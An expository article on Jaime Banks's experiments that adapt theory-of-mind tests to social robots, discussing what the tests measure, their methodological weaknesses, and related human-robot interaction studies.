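# Jaime Banks's theory-of-mind tests with social robots

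## Why test people's theory of mind on robots

Jaime Banks, a communication scientist at Syracuse University, studies how people make sense of machines that look or act somewhat like people. In two papers that appeared in print in 2020 and 2021, she adapted tests that psychologists use to find out whether someone reasons about other people's minds, replacing the human characters with robots. Participants saw either a robot or a person in the same role and answered questions about what they had seen. Banks wanted to know whether they would explain the robot's behaviour in terms of beliefs, intentions and feelings, as they do with other people's behaviour.

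The first paper, Banks's *Theory of Mind in Social Robots* (2020), is about the theory of mind that human participants apply to robots, though a newcomer could take the title to mean that the robots have it. A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, face or gesture. Experiments on human observers cannot show whether such a machine has a mind or could work out what somebody else is thinking.

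### Theory of mind and mentalizing

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) used it for the ability to attribute purposes, beliefs and other states of mind to oneself and to other creatures. They called this a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, so they have to be inferred, and because the system of inferences can be used to predict behaviour.

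Suppose a man needs his prescription and believes the pharmacy shuts at six. At a quarter to six he will hurry out, even if the pharmacy is actually open until eight, because he acts on his belief. A neighbour who knew the real opening hours and ignored the man's belief would expect him to stay at home.

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her short videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach some bananas, froze the last five seconds, and offered her two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, but they did not take this as proof that she had a theory of mind. They had put every object in every scene so that she could not choose by matching objects in the photograph to objects on the screen. But she might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the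 piece that completed it, or put herself in the actor's place, which would credit him with a purpose but not with any knowledge. They thought it more likely that she believed the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them, but they needed further experiments to argue for this.

Tests with robots have the same difficulty, because the experimenter hears an answer and has to infer the reasoning behind it. Premack and Woodruff also set aside whether the chimpanzee's inferences were accurate. Doing the same is useful here, since someone who attributes a belief to a robot has used theory of mind whether or not the robot believes anything.

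Theory of mind is the capacity to infer others' mental states, and mentalizing is the use of that capacity. Some writers treat the two terms as synonyms, but the difference matters for robots because it is uncertain whether adults, most of whom have theory of mind, use it on a machine.

### What people do with computers

Research that began with desktop computers gave some reason to think they might. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues took findings about how people treat each other and reran the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people to see whether the findings held. In an early talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) reported that people who knew computers well still judged them by social rules, for instance that praise from another is more valid than self-praise. The group also found that people rated a computer's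 performance more favourably when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as people soften their opinion of a colleague who asks for it face to face.

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) found that depending on a computer was enough to make students treat it as a teammate. They had 56 undergraduates rank twelve items by their importance for survival in the desert, discuss the items with a computer, and then rank them again. They told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. These students saw the computer as more similar to themselves, thought its information was better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to its suggestions, although the computer gave everyone identical information. Telling students that they were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer" had no such effect.

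Nass and his co-authors wrote that people behaved as if computers warranted human treatment, while knowing that the machines did not. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) later argued that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers", meaning that users follow social habits without reflecting on them. Reeves and Nass, in *The Media Equation*, extended the claim to television and other media, and suggested that the human brain has not evolved quickly enough to treat them differently from real people and places.

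In *It feels, therefore it is*, Koban and Banks (2023) review the older work and note the claim that people treated social machines in humanlike ways, then immediately and uniformly denied that the machines might have minds. The computer experiments measured social conduct, so they could not show whether people also reasoned about what was going on inside the machine. People can be polite without mentalizing. For example, someone can thank a cash machine out of habit without supposing that it believes or wants anything.

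The findings may also be out of date. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA is short for "computers are social actors"), Heyselaar (2023) directly replicated the original study and found that participants no longer interacted with desktop computers as if they were human. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may hold only for emergent technology. If so, it probably still applied to social robots when Banks ran her tests, since few people had any experience of them, but answers collected around 2020 may not hold once robots become ordinary.

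### Humanlike cues or a different kind of thing

A robot can give people far more social cues than a 1990s desktop computer could. In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) list face, eye gaze, gesture, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape as cues that should each be enough to evoke a social response. A humanoid robot can have all five, yet its casing and joints make it clear that it is a machine. Koban and Banks describe how inconsistently people classify robots. When people have to divide humans, animals and robots into two groups, they typically put humans with animals and leave robots out. Children and adolescents tend to class social robots as partly animate and partly inanimate. In other research, people thought of a robot as a companion during meaningful social interaction and as a tool when using it for a task.

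Two predictions follow, and the computer research does not show which is right. The first is that people mentalize anything that gives off readable humanlike signals, so their answers about a robot should resemble their answers about a human who behaves the same way. The second is that people consider robots a different kind of thing and interpret their behaviour accordingly, so their answers should differ even when the signals are identical, and perhaps differ more for a robot that looks more like a machine. In December 2019, Banks told the Texas public radio station KTTZ, in *Studying Human-Machine Communication*, that researchers could carry over what they know about how humans deal with humans, or they could expect something different. She wanted to keep the question open and test it.

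The evidence at the time was mixed. Wykowska's *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* (2020) reviewed experiments that compared responses to robots and humans. In one, participants followed a human face's gaze more strongly than a robot's, but the difference depended less on the face than on whether they believed a person or a program controlled the eyes. That favours the second prediction. In another gaze experiment, responses depended on how reliable the gaze was as a guide rather than on the type of face, which favours the first. Studies of mentalizing also conflicted. A brain-imaging study found that areas associated with mentalizing responded only to human partners, while other researchers found that people described the behaviour of robots and humans in similar terms, including when they ascribed intentions. Wykowska thought that differences in how researchers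 measured the attribution of mental states might explain some of the conflict.

The label also seems to matter in conversation. Schechtman, challenging Reeves and Nass, found crucial differences between how people talked with computer programs and with partners they believed to be people.

Both predictions could also be partly right, if quick reactions follow cues and considered judgments follow categories. Banks has since leaned towards a similar view of quick reactions. Banks wrote in the 2024 conference paper *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* that the non-conscious processes behind mentalizing are probably not so different for social robots and humans, and that mentalizing may be people's default. A person might then mentalize a robot on the spot but, on reflection, deny that it has a mind.

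### Three questions about the same robot

The phrase "seeing a mind in a robot" covers three things that should be kept separate. If a woman watches a robot roll up to an empty cupboard and an experimenter asks her why it went there, she might reply, "It thought the cups were inside." Her answer is an implicit signal of mentalizing, because it explains the action by a belief even though the experimenter never asked whether the robot has a mind. The signal is not conclusive, since people also say that a car doesn't want to start.

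The experimenter next gives her a list of abilities to rate. She agrees that the robot can move on its own and disagrees that it can feel happy. Judging which mental capacities an agent has is called mind perception. Psychologists disagree about how to group these capacities. A well-known scheme divides them into agency, which covers intention and action, and experience, which covers sensation and feeling. The psychologist Bertram Malle proposed three groups for work with robots: perceiving and acting in the world, feeling emotions, and reasoning about other people and about right and wrong.

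Finally, the experimenter asks her directly whether the robot has a mind, and she says no. A yes would have been mind ascription, the explicit assignment of a mind to an agent. Koban and Banks describe the difference as "seeing mind" versus "assigning mind" and treat the two as distinct processes, while some other researchers count both as attributing mental states. The distinction seems useful, because with it the woman's answers are consistent. She used a belief to explain an action, saw some capacities in the robot but not others, and declined to conclude that it has a mind. People who do ascribe a mind to something often also extend respect and moral status to it.

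Developmental psychologists use the word "implicit" differently. In *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, Powell, Hobbs and colleagues contrast explicit tasks, in which a child answers an experimenter's direct question, with implicit ones, in which researchers measure children's spontaneous attention or behaviour. In the best-known implicit task, infants looked longer when a person reached for an object where it really was than when she reached where she falsely believed it to be.

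By that standard, Banks's tests are explicit because her participants answer questions. She calls the signals implicit because the tests do not ask whether the character has a mind, and she infers mentalizing from the content of the answers. A mentalistic answer therefore does not show that the reaction was automatic or unconscious. Looking times might not have been more reliable, since Powell and colleagues could not reproduce, in two large samples, the finding that 18-month-olds expect people to act on specific false beliefs.

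### How Banks came to the question

Before she studied robots, Banks spent more than eight years studying the relationships between video game players and their avatars, the characters they control on screen. She told WVU Today, West Virginia University's news service, that players do many arguably immoral things in games and sometimes blame the avatar when they don't want to take responsibility. She began to wonder what would happen to this shifting of blame with machines that people could not fully control.

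Banks met Valkyrie, a humanoid robot built by NASA, at a robotics conference in 2017. It is six feet two inches tall and weighs about 300 pounds. Its makers were demonstrating how it navigates with sensors, and Banks saw her own face flash across the robot's visual field. "I saw that robot see me and that blew my mind," she recalls in Syracuse University's *The Rise of AI Companionship*. For a moment the robot felt to her like someone, and she wondered whether other people saw minds in machines too. That is roughly what her tests would look for, although a questionnaire is unlikely to capture a reaction as vivid as hers.

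In 2018 Banks, then an assistant professor at West Virginia University, won a three-year, $730,000 award from the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. It funded a planned series of eleven studies on robots' perceived moral agency, which is whether people think a robot can consider right and wrong and act accordingly. This question is related to mentalizing, and the Air Force was interested in trust between humans and machines that work together. By the end of 2019 Banks was an associate professor at Texas Tech University, the affiliation on her first theory-of-mind paper. She later moved to Syracuse's School of Information Studies, which named her to an endowed professorship in 2024. Her more recent work includes AI companions, and with a National Science Foundation grant she plans to study whether people benefit from them partly because they see the AI as someone.

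### The main papers

- **September 2019 online, May 2020 in print:** Banks, *Theory of Mind in Social Robots*. Five tests with three robots and a human for comparison ("the 2020 study").
- **2021:** Banks, *Of like mind: The (mostly) similar mentalizing of robots and humans*. Theory-of-mind tests with a humanoid robot named Ray, on video for one sample and in the same room for another ("the 2021 study").
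- **December 2023 online, 2024 in print:** Koban and Banks, *It feels, therefore it is*. A new analysis of six earlier data sets, 967 people in all, including those in both samples of the 2021 study who had seen the robot.

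## The five tests and how they were adapted to robots

In the 2020 study, Banks gave people five theory-of-mind tests about one of three robots or a human. The robots varied in how humanlike they were, and the human was a control to show how people answer when the character certainly has a mind. Each participant saw only one of the four characters, so nobody could compare a robot with the human and adjust their answers.

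The study needs the human control because adults often explain what other people do without mentioning a thought or feeling. If someone asks why a woman is walking to the fridge, "the milk is in there" is a normal reply. A small share of mentalistic answers about a robot is therefore hard to interpret without the share for a human in the same scene. In two of Banks's tests, only about 10–20% of the whole sample gave mentalistic answers.

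Using several robots helps separate the two predictions from the research on computers. If answers depend on humanlike cues, they should vary from robot to robot. If they depend on whether something is categorized as a robot or a human, all three robots should differ from the human. The separation is imperfect, though, because a less humanlike robot will often also have a less expressive face and voice.

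Participants explained some of what they saw in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations. Such explanations show more of a person's reasoning than multiple-choice answers would, but the coders have to decide what counts as a mental state.

### Passing a test without thinking about a mind

Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021), in *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas*, warn that it is easy to design an apparent theory-of-mind test that can be solved using simple perceptual cues. Their example is a series of honeybee experiments in which the ecologist James Gould took foraging bees to a boat carrying flowers in the middle of a lake. The foragers flew back to the hive and danced to indicate the boat's location, but no other bees set off towards it. When Gould moved the boat close to the opposite shore, other bees did fly to it after the dance.

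Perhaps the other bees "disbelieved" the first report, since flowers don't grow in the middle of a lake. But the foragers might also have smelled of lake water. To check, the experimenters moved the hive to a field and set up flowers in the corresponding positions. The recruits still preferred the position that matched the shoreline, even though the foragers could no longer smell of lake water.

Banks's participants could also have answered questions about a robot without reasoning about a mind. Koban and Banks describe the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between ways of predicting behaviour. In the "intentional stance", someone predicts what a thing will do by treating it as a system with a mind of its own. In the "design stance", they rely on what its designer intended. People can nearly always take the design stance towards a robot but hardly ever towards a human. Two people could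 therefore give the same answer, one about a robot and one about a human, after reasoning quite differently.

### White lies

The white lie test comes from a set of short stories that the psychologist Francesca Happé published in 1994 as an advanced test of theory of mind. In one of them, a girl has been hoping for a rabbit for Christmas, but her parents give her a set of encyclopaedias. She tells them it is just what she wanted. The experimenter asks whether this is true and why she said it. Happé wanted to know whether people explained the remark with a mental state or a physical fact.

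In Banks's version, the speaker may be a robot. For example, it might warmly thank someone for a present it has no use for. The explanation "It didn't want to hurt her feelings" suggests mentalizing because it attributes to the robot a purpose and an idea of how someone else would feel. Noticing that the robot's words were untrue only requires comparing them with the facts.

"It was being polite" is harder to classify. The participant may mean that the robot cared about the giver's feelings, or just that people say thank you for presents. With a robot, a programmer may literally have written that rule into the software.

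### Intentions behind actions

Yves Sarfati and colleagues developed the original behavioural intention task in 1997 for research on schizophrenia. They showed people wordless comic strips and asked them to pick the picture that completed the story. The task was meant to test whether people could work out what the character was trying to do. But as with the similar task that Premack and Woodruff gave the chimpanzee Sarah, someone could pass it by completing a familiar sequence.

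For the robot version, coders looked for mentalistic explanations of the character's actions. If a robot carries a parcel towards a door, "it wants to deliver the parcel" would be mentalistic, but "the door is the way out" would not. This is stricter than asking people to predict the next action, because they can predict that the robot will go through the door just by extending its path.

But as with the car that doesn't want to start, someone who says the robot wants to deliver the parcel may only mean that this is its job. Asking what the robot would do if somebody blocked the door might help, since a person who thinks it has a goal should expect it to look for another way out. Even then, the participant might give that answer only because they expect the designers to have planned for blocked doors.

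### Faces and voices

In psychology, affect means emotion, including its outward display. The facial affect test draws on work reviewed in Simon Baron-Cohen's 2001 survey of theory of mind in typical development and autism. Participants saw the character's facial expression, and an explanation that referred to an emotional state, such as that a robot is smiling because it is happy, counted as a sign of mentalizing.

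Answering "happy" takes very little thought about the robot. People also call a smiley face happy because they have learned what the pattern stands for, though they know it doesn't feel anything. "Happy" could therefore describe the robot's expression rather than what the robot feels. A participant who says the robot is smiling because somebody programmed it to is probably thinking harder about the cause, but this answer wouldn't count.

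The vocal affect test comes from The Awareness of Social Inference Test (TASIT), which Skye McDonald and colleagues developed for clinical use. Viewers watch filmed conversations in which some speakers are sincere and others sarcastic. When someone says "great job" after a waiter drops a tray, the viewer has to notice that the speaker means the opposite. Banks counted detecting the character's sarcasm as a sign of mentalizing.

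Recognising sarcasm usually takes more than labelling a smile, because the listener has to see that the speaker thinks the job was bad and expects others to realise this. But English speakers have a familiar sarcastic drawl, which a listener could recognise much as they recognise a smile, without following the speaker's reasoning.

The test can also miss mentalizing. If a robot's synthetic voice is too flat, participants may take "great job" as sincere praise even if they regard the robot as a thinking character. Nobody who saw the least humanlike robot detected sarcasm, and its voice could well be the reason. The facial test has a similar problem with robots whose faces can't form a clear expression.

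### False beliefs

*The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) traces the false-belief test to Dennett, who outlined it in a 1978 commentary on Premack and Woodruff's paper. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned it into an experiment with children in 1983. In their story, a boy puts some chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it while he is out. A later version with two dolls, Sally and Anne, gave the test its popular name.

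With a robot as the character, the test could run as follows:

1. The robot puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room.
2. While it is away, a person moves the ball to a box.
3. The robot returns to get the ball, and the participant has to predict where it will look.

The participant knows that the ball is in the box, but also that the robot last saw it in the basket. The answer "It will look where it left the ball" counts as a sign of mentalizing because it is based on the robot's belief, whereas "It will look where the ball is" is based only on the facts. According to Michelson and colleagues, the test probably requires memory, as well as inferences about what the character wants, what it has seen and what it falsely believes.

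The robot's belief has to be false for the test to work. If the robot had stayed and watched the person move the ball, it would correctly believe that the ball was in the box. A participant who thought about the robot's belief and one who thought only about the ball would then both answer "the box", and the experimenter couldn't tell them apart.

Adults can normally pass this test when the character is human, so a wrong answer about a robot probably doesn't mean they lack theory of mind. Thellman and Ziemke suggest using the test to find out whether people successfully apply theory of mind to a particular robot. *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) reports that they don't always do so, and links people's answers to uncertainties specific to robots.

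One such uncertainty is what the robot can perceive. Thellman and Ziemke imagine three robots on a busy street. One can detect objects behind walls, one can't see through glass, and one has roughly human senses. To predict what each will do, a pedestrian would have to keep track of what each one perceives. In the ball test, a participant might suppose that the robot can sense the ball through the side of the box, or that it gets pictures from a camera in the room. The answer "It will look in the box" would then follow from what the participant thinks the robot knows, but the test would score it as a failure.

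A correct answer is ambiguous too. The participant may reason that the robot stored the ball's last location and will go there, as a satnav with an old map directs drivers to a closed road. This doesn't seem to require thinking of the robot as having a mind. But Thellman and Ziemke quote Dennett's view that the calculation is the same whether one credits a computer with "beliefs or belief-analogues or information complexes". The participant still has to separate the robot's information from the facts and use that information to predict what the robot will do.

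Both points seem right. A correct answer is good evidence that the participant tracked what the robot had a chance to find out, but weaker evidence that they thought of this information as a belief.

The wording of the question could bias people's answers. "Where does the robot think the ball is?" presupposes that the robot thinks, while "Where will the robot look?" does so less openly. Thellman and Ziemke cite a large meta-analysis in which this kind of difference had no significant effect on children's success. They add that researchers who still worry about wording can record where people look before the character moves, without asking them anything.

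### Which tests are most open to shortcuts

This section lists the tests from the easiest to pass without mentalizing to the hardest. The order is an editorial judgment based on the logic of the tests, not one of Banks's findings.

1. **Facial affect.** Naming a familiar expression is enough.
2. **Vocal affect.** A listener can recognise a sarcastic tone, but usually also has to notice that it clashes with the words or the situation.
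3. **Behavioural intention.** The participant has to offer a mentalistic reason, though "it wants to" may be just a manner of speaking.
4. **False belief.** The facts alone lead to the wrong answer, but a rule about stored locations leads to the right one.
5. **White lie.** A good explanation mentions what the speaker wanted somebody else to feel, which is difficult to reach by a rule about machines.

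The white lie test is slightly more convincing than the false-belief test, but only if participants have to explain the lie. If they only had to say whether the statement was true, it would be the weakest test on the list. The false-belief test would be more convincing if participants also had to explain their prediction, because researchers could then tell "it thinks the ball is still there" from "that's the last location in its memory."

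### When the robot takes the test

Many roboticists are interested in the reverse of what Banks studied, a robot that can reason about people. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) describes a 2002 paper by Brian Scassellati as the first systematic attempt to bring developmental models of theory of mind into robotics. The 2026 paper also criticises the false-belief task because it is built on the assumption that we understand others by observing their behaviour and working out what is happening inside them. Banks's participants were also observers, so their answers may not show how they would treat a robot they were interacting with themselves.

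Sturgeon, Palmer and colleagues (2019), in *Perception of Social Intelligence in Robots Performing False-Belief Tasks*, gave a false-belief test to NAO, a small humanoid robot. Sixty people watched a video in which an experimenter put a ball under a cup and left the room. A second experimenter moved the ball under a bag while the robot watched. When the first experimenter came back, somebody asked the robot where she would look for the ball. In one version it answered "under the cup", which is correct, and in the other "under the bag". Both answers were scripted.

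Viewers who saw the robot pass rated it as more intelligent and better at recognising and predicting what people think. They also rated it better at telling individuals apart, which neither video tested, so a single right answer seems to have improved their general impression of the robot. They did not find it significantly more lifelike.

The robot that failed the test also got a question wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't include a robot that made a mistake unrelated to other people's beliefs, such as misremembering where the ball had been. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how much viewers were responding to the robot's apparent theory of mind and how much to its correct answer.

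The researchers also paused the video before the robot answered and asked viewers what they expected it to say. Forty-five of the 60 expected the correct answer. This question is closer to what Banks measured because viewers had to predict the robot's answer. They may have thought the robot understood the experimenter's false belief, or they may have solved the puzzle themselves and assumed the robot would give the same answer.

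In *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024) inferred what people attributed to a robot from their predictions about where it would locate a ball that someone had moved. These implicit attributions influenced how people then played a game with a virtual version of the robot, but not how they rated its reasoning when asked directly. Seeing the robot identify the right location changed the ratings but not how people played. Ratings like those in the NAO study may therefore be a poor guide to the attributions that Banks's tests were meant to detect.

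## Where answers about robots matched answers about humans

In the 2020 study, Banks found consistent signals of mentalizing in people's answers about the human and all three robots, "so long as the social cues are similar and interpretable". This fits the prediction that people mentalize anything that gives off readable humanlike cues.

The condition about cues makes the claim hard to test, though. If a robot drew fewer mentalistic answers than the human, one could always say that its face or voice was hard to read. Researchers would need a separate measure of how readable the cues are. For instance, they could play the robot's voice to people who think it belongs to a human and ask whether the speaker is being sarcastic. If these listeners heard the sarcasm but people watching the robot missed it, a hard-to-read voice couldn't explain the difference.

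*The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people were far more likely to think a realistic humanoid robot could act independently and feel emotions if it had eyes. The research concerned mind perception, so it doesn't show whether people would explain an eyeless robot's behaviour differently.

### The five tests in 2020

The white lie test has the clearest scoring rule. Under Banks's codebook, an explanation is mentalistic if it mentions any thought, feeling, motivation or condition suggesting that the character was actively thinking about how to respond. Lee and Hahn (2024), in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, used the same codebook for a chatbot named Allen. They showed 137 people in Korea a cartoon in which Allen gets a present it didn't want and says it likes the present. "The chatbot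 might not want to hurt the gift giver's feelings" counted as mentalistic, while an answer that referred to the chatbot's algorithm did not. Eighty-three people, or 61%, gave mentalistic explanations.

Lee and Hahn's result shows that most people will explain a machine's white lie by a mental state even when the machine has no body or voice. It can't show that people treat chatbots and humans alike, because the study had no human character for comparison. The participants had just rated whether Allen could think or feel pain, which may have prompted them to think about minds. Lee and Hahn point out that nearly 40% gave no mentalistic explanation.

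People's explanations were also related to how they had reacted to Allen in an earlier conversation about a stressful event. When Allen had offered sympathy, people who later explained the lie in terms of mental states rated its messages 4.5 out of 7 for effectiveness, and the others rated them 3.2. When Allen had only asked questions, the two groups' ratings were nearly the same. This is some evidence that people who say "it didn't want to hurt her feelings" mean it as more than a figure of speech. But people who liked Allen's sympathy may simply have been more willing to attribute kind motives to it.

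Only about 10–20% of Banks's sample gave mentalistic answers in two of the tests, behavioural intention and facial affect. Such low rates make it easier to find similarity between robots and humans, because if only 15% of people mention a mental state when the character is human, the figure for a robot can't be more than 15 points lower. Even if people mentalized the robots about as much as the human, most may not have visibly mentalized either.

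In the vocal affect test, no participant detected the least humanlike robot's sarcasm. This is the clearest known exception to the general pattern. Banks noted that it also ruled out the robust test she would otherwise have used to compare the groups' averages. Such a test uses the spread of answers within each group, and a group in which everyone answers alike has no spread.

Banks's general finding also applies to the false-belief test. This conflicts somewhat with the other 2020 paper, which reported that some adults fail this test when the believer is a robot. Both results could be right if Banks's scene left less doubt about what the robot could perceive, or if failures were too uncommon to stand out in her groups.

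### Whether the coders agreed

For the behavioural intention and facial affect tests, Banks relied on percent agreement, the share of answers that the coders classified the same way. Researchers usually prefer a measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, but Banks argued that these measures understate agreement when the thing being coded is rare.

To illustrate the problem, suppose two coders read 100 explanations and each marks ten as mentalistic, but only six of these are the same. They agree on 92 explanations, the six that both marked and the 86 that neither did. If each had marked ten at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, so here it is 10/18, or 0.56. If each coder had marked fifty and they had still agreed on 92, chance agreement would have been 50 and kappa 0.84.

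Banks is right that the rarity of mentalistic explanations lowers kappa, but it also inflates percent agreement. In the first case, the coders agreed on only six of the fourteen explanations that at least one of them considered mentalistic, which is worrying because the study is about those explanations. If coding errors are equally common for robots and humans, they also tend to shrink any real difference between the groups.

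The white lie test seems more reliable. Lee and Hahn's two coders reached a kappa of 0.86 using Banks's codebook, and mentalistic answers were common enough in their sample for kappa to be a fair measure.

### One robot with two faces

In the 2021 study, Banks repeated the five kinds of test with one robot, named Ray. Ray was a RoboThespian, a human-sized android made by the British company Engineered Arts, with a lighted white body shell and a female American voice. Some participants saw Ray with a humanlike face, some saw Ray with a machine-like face, and others saw a human in the same role.

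Changing Ray's face isolated humanlike appearance better than using several robots would have, because Ray's body and voice stayed the same. But the study tested only one robot, which was quite humanlike. Even with its machine-like face, Ray had a human-shaped body and spoke like a woman.

A hidden person controlled Ray, choosing from a fixed set of responses. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz procedure. It lets them show every participant nearly the same behaviour, without the misheard words or awkward silences of an autonomous robot. The study was about what people attribute to robots, so it doesn't matter that Ray wasn't choosing its own words. But a human operator may have a good sense of when to speak, and this timing could itself be a humanlike cue. People might mentalize less with a robot that keeps pausing at the wrong moment.

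The robot's name could also have affected the answers. Koban and Banks explain that the researchers consistently called the robot "Ray" and "she" so that participants wouldn't each decide on its gender. This was sensible, but it is also how one introduces a person. Banks may have found similar answers about the robot and the human partly because the researchers had already presented the robot as a "she".

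Banks ran the tests with two samples. In the first, 125 people watched Ray on video. They were a mix of university students and people from crowdsourcing platforms, with an average age of 33. In the second, 74 students with an average age of 20 met Ray in person. These figures exclude the people who saw the human.

Banks concluded that people's mentalizing of robots and humans was more alike than not, but that three things may reduce it for robots: non-literal language, live interaction, and reliance on rules of thumb about robots as a class. The first fits the sarcasm result from 2020. People may expect a robot to mean exactly what it says, and so hear a sarcastic remark as sincere or as a mistake. One rule of thumb is that "robots only do what someone programmed them to do". Someone who applies it has an explanation before looking at what a particular robot is doing.

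The rules of thumb give some support to the prediction that people treat robots as a different kind of thing. *The robotic mentalist* (Finkel and Krämer, 2022) summarizes Banks as finding that implicit mentalizing might be similar for robots and humans, and that most differences come from explicit attempts to ascribe a mind. That seems a fair summary of the main pattern, but it omits the possible reductions in the implicit tests.

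### How similar is "similar"?

Finding no significant difference between two groups doesn't prove that they are the same, because the groups may be too small to reveal a real difference. This applies even to the "robust test of equality of means" that Banks mentions, because such tests assume the averages are equal and measure the evidence against that assumption.

The 74 people who met Ray in person each saw one of two faces, so an even split would put 37 in each group. A study with 38 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 50% of one group and 80% of the other giving a mentalistic answer. It would need almost 390 people per group to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%.

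Differences in rare answers are also hard to detect with small groups. Suppose 20% of people would give a mentalistic explanation for a human's action and only 10% would for a robot's. Most people would consider that difference important, but with 38 people per group, researchers would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting it. They would need about 200 per group for an 80% chance.

Equal results in groups of 38 don't rule out a sizeable difference. If 19 people in each group gave a mentalistic answer, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 22 percentage points higher for the human to 22 points higher for the robot.

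Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two groups are practically the same. They decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say ten percentage points, and then check whether the data rule out a larger one. With answers split around 50–50, this would take roughly 430 people per group, even if there were no real difference. That is probably too many for an experiment in which each participant has to meet a robot, but it would be feasible with videos.

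Small differences also warrant caution, because five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant difference about 23% of the time even if people mentalized robots exactly as they do humans. The possible effect of non-literal language is more believable than a one-off result, since there is some evidence for it in both of Banks's studies.

The results still provide some evidence of similarity. Banks found the same broad pattern in three separate samples and with four or more robot appearances, depending on how one counts Ray's faces. She would very likely have noticed if people regularly mentalized humans but almost never robots, though she could easily have missed a moderate difference.

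### Faster answers about humans

Banks recorded what people answered, but people can reach the same answer with different amounts of effort. Tidoni, Holle and colleagues (2022) measured speed as well as accuracy in *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction*. In six experiments, participants saw a character appear behind a table and turn its gaze towards an object or elsewhere. The character was a man, a woman, one of two humanoid robots, or a triangular object without eyes.

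In three of the six experiments by Tidoni and colleagues, participants only had to report where the character was looking, which doesn't require thinking about its mind. In the other three, they had to say what it was looking at or what it was going to do, and they did this faster for humans than for robots. Tidoni and colleagues argue that this difference came from mentalizing, or inferring what is in another's mind, because the difference didn't appear in the simpler tasks.

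In one of the simpler tasks, the 74 participants in the final analysis noticed a human looking to their left 28 milliseconds faster than they noticed a robot doing so. No other difference in speed survived correction for multiple comparisons, and overall accuracy didn't depend on whether the human or the robot was looking. So the argument isn't conclusive, but one small difference in one direction is a weak basis for rejecting it.

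The speed result is consistent with Banks's findings. If someone takes slightly longer to work out what a robot intends but gives the same answer as for a human, Banks's coders will record a match, while response times will show a difference. Response times are more sensitive, but they are also affected by things unrelated to mentalizing, such as an unfamiliar face, which is why the simpler tasks were needed.

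### What brain imaging adds

Brain imaging results are mixed. In one experiment described in Wykowska's review, mentalizing areas responded to human partners but not to a robot or a computer program. By contrast, *Domain‐specific and domain‐general neural network engagement during human–robot interactions* reports no difference in the theory-of-mind network, a set of brain regions associated with reasoning about mental states, between interactions with a human and with a robot.

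In the second experiment, listening to the robot did produce more activity than listening to the human in the language network, especially in areas associated with comprehension, and in the network for perceiving people. Perhaps people had to work harder to follow the robot's speech. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of conversation differ at a lower, perceptual level but not at a higher cognitive one. Their conclusion about the higher level has the same weakness as Banks's, because it rests partly on not finding a difference.

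A viewer watching Ray thank a man for an ugly scarf might need a moment to get used to the synthetic voice and then say, "She didn't want to hurt his feelings." A coder would count this as matching the answer people give about a human. A timing experiment might show a delay, and a brain scan might show extra effort in listening but ordinary activity in the theory-of-mind network. All three findings would be correct, and they would conflict only if one were treated as the sole measure of mentalizing.

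Wykowska also describes a study that got a different result from Banks's, although it measured something fairly close to what she did. Levin and colleagues gave people open-ended scenarios and found that they ascribed intentions significantly more often to humans than to robots. The scenarios may explain the difference if they left participants to rely on their general idea of robots, whereas Banks's participants could watch a particular robot behave. This would also fit Banks's suggestion that rules of thumb about robots reduce mentalizing.

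### Meeting the robot in person

Most theory-of-mind research uses screens or short written stories, which *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* (2024) criticises as distant from everyday situations. Banks's live sample was therefore a valuable addition. Her suggestion that live interaction may reduce mentalizing is a little surprising, since a robot might seem more like a person when it is in the room. One possible explanation is that people in the room can hear the motors and notice delays, and they have to think about their own part in the conversation.

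It is hard to tell how much of the change came from being in the room with Ray, because the people who met Ray were on average 13 years younger than those who watched the videos, and the researchers recruited the two groups differently. Isolating the effect of presence would require randomly assigning people from the same pool to a live or a recorded version.

Physical presence might affect mentalizing even when there is no robot. In *The Effect of Social Presence on Mentalizing Behavior*, Morgan, Carroll and colleagues (2022) designed two studies to test this in adults, using human characters who either acted out the task in front of the participant or appeared in a recording. One study used a first-order task, about what someone believes, and the other used a second-order task, about what someone thinks another person believes. A robot study needs the same comparison for its human character,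 because a drop in mentalizing with a live robot might otherwise be a general effect of having anyone in the room.

In Koban and Banks's data, people who met Ray in person rated its ability to feel emotions at an average of 3.7 out of 7, compared with 2.7 among those who saw it on video. The two groups gave almost identical ratings of its ability to perceive and act in the world. If live interaction does reduce mentalizing in the tests, it doesn't seem to lower people's ratings of the robot's emotional capacities, though the groups' differences in age and recruitment could explain this result too.

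Banks again had difficulty with live robots in a 2024 paper, which tested whether people judge a robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness together, as a single quick impression. Among 422 people who watched a video of a RoboThespian, also named Ray, the ratings rose and fell together. When she moved from video to in-person meetings, the combined measure became unstable. The 2024 experiments didn't use the theory-of-mind tests, but they are another reason not to assume that people will judge a robot in person as they do on video.

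## What people say when asked whether the robot has a mind

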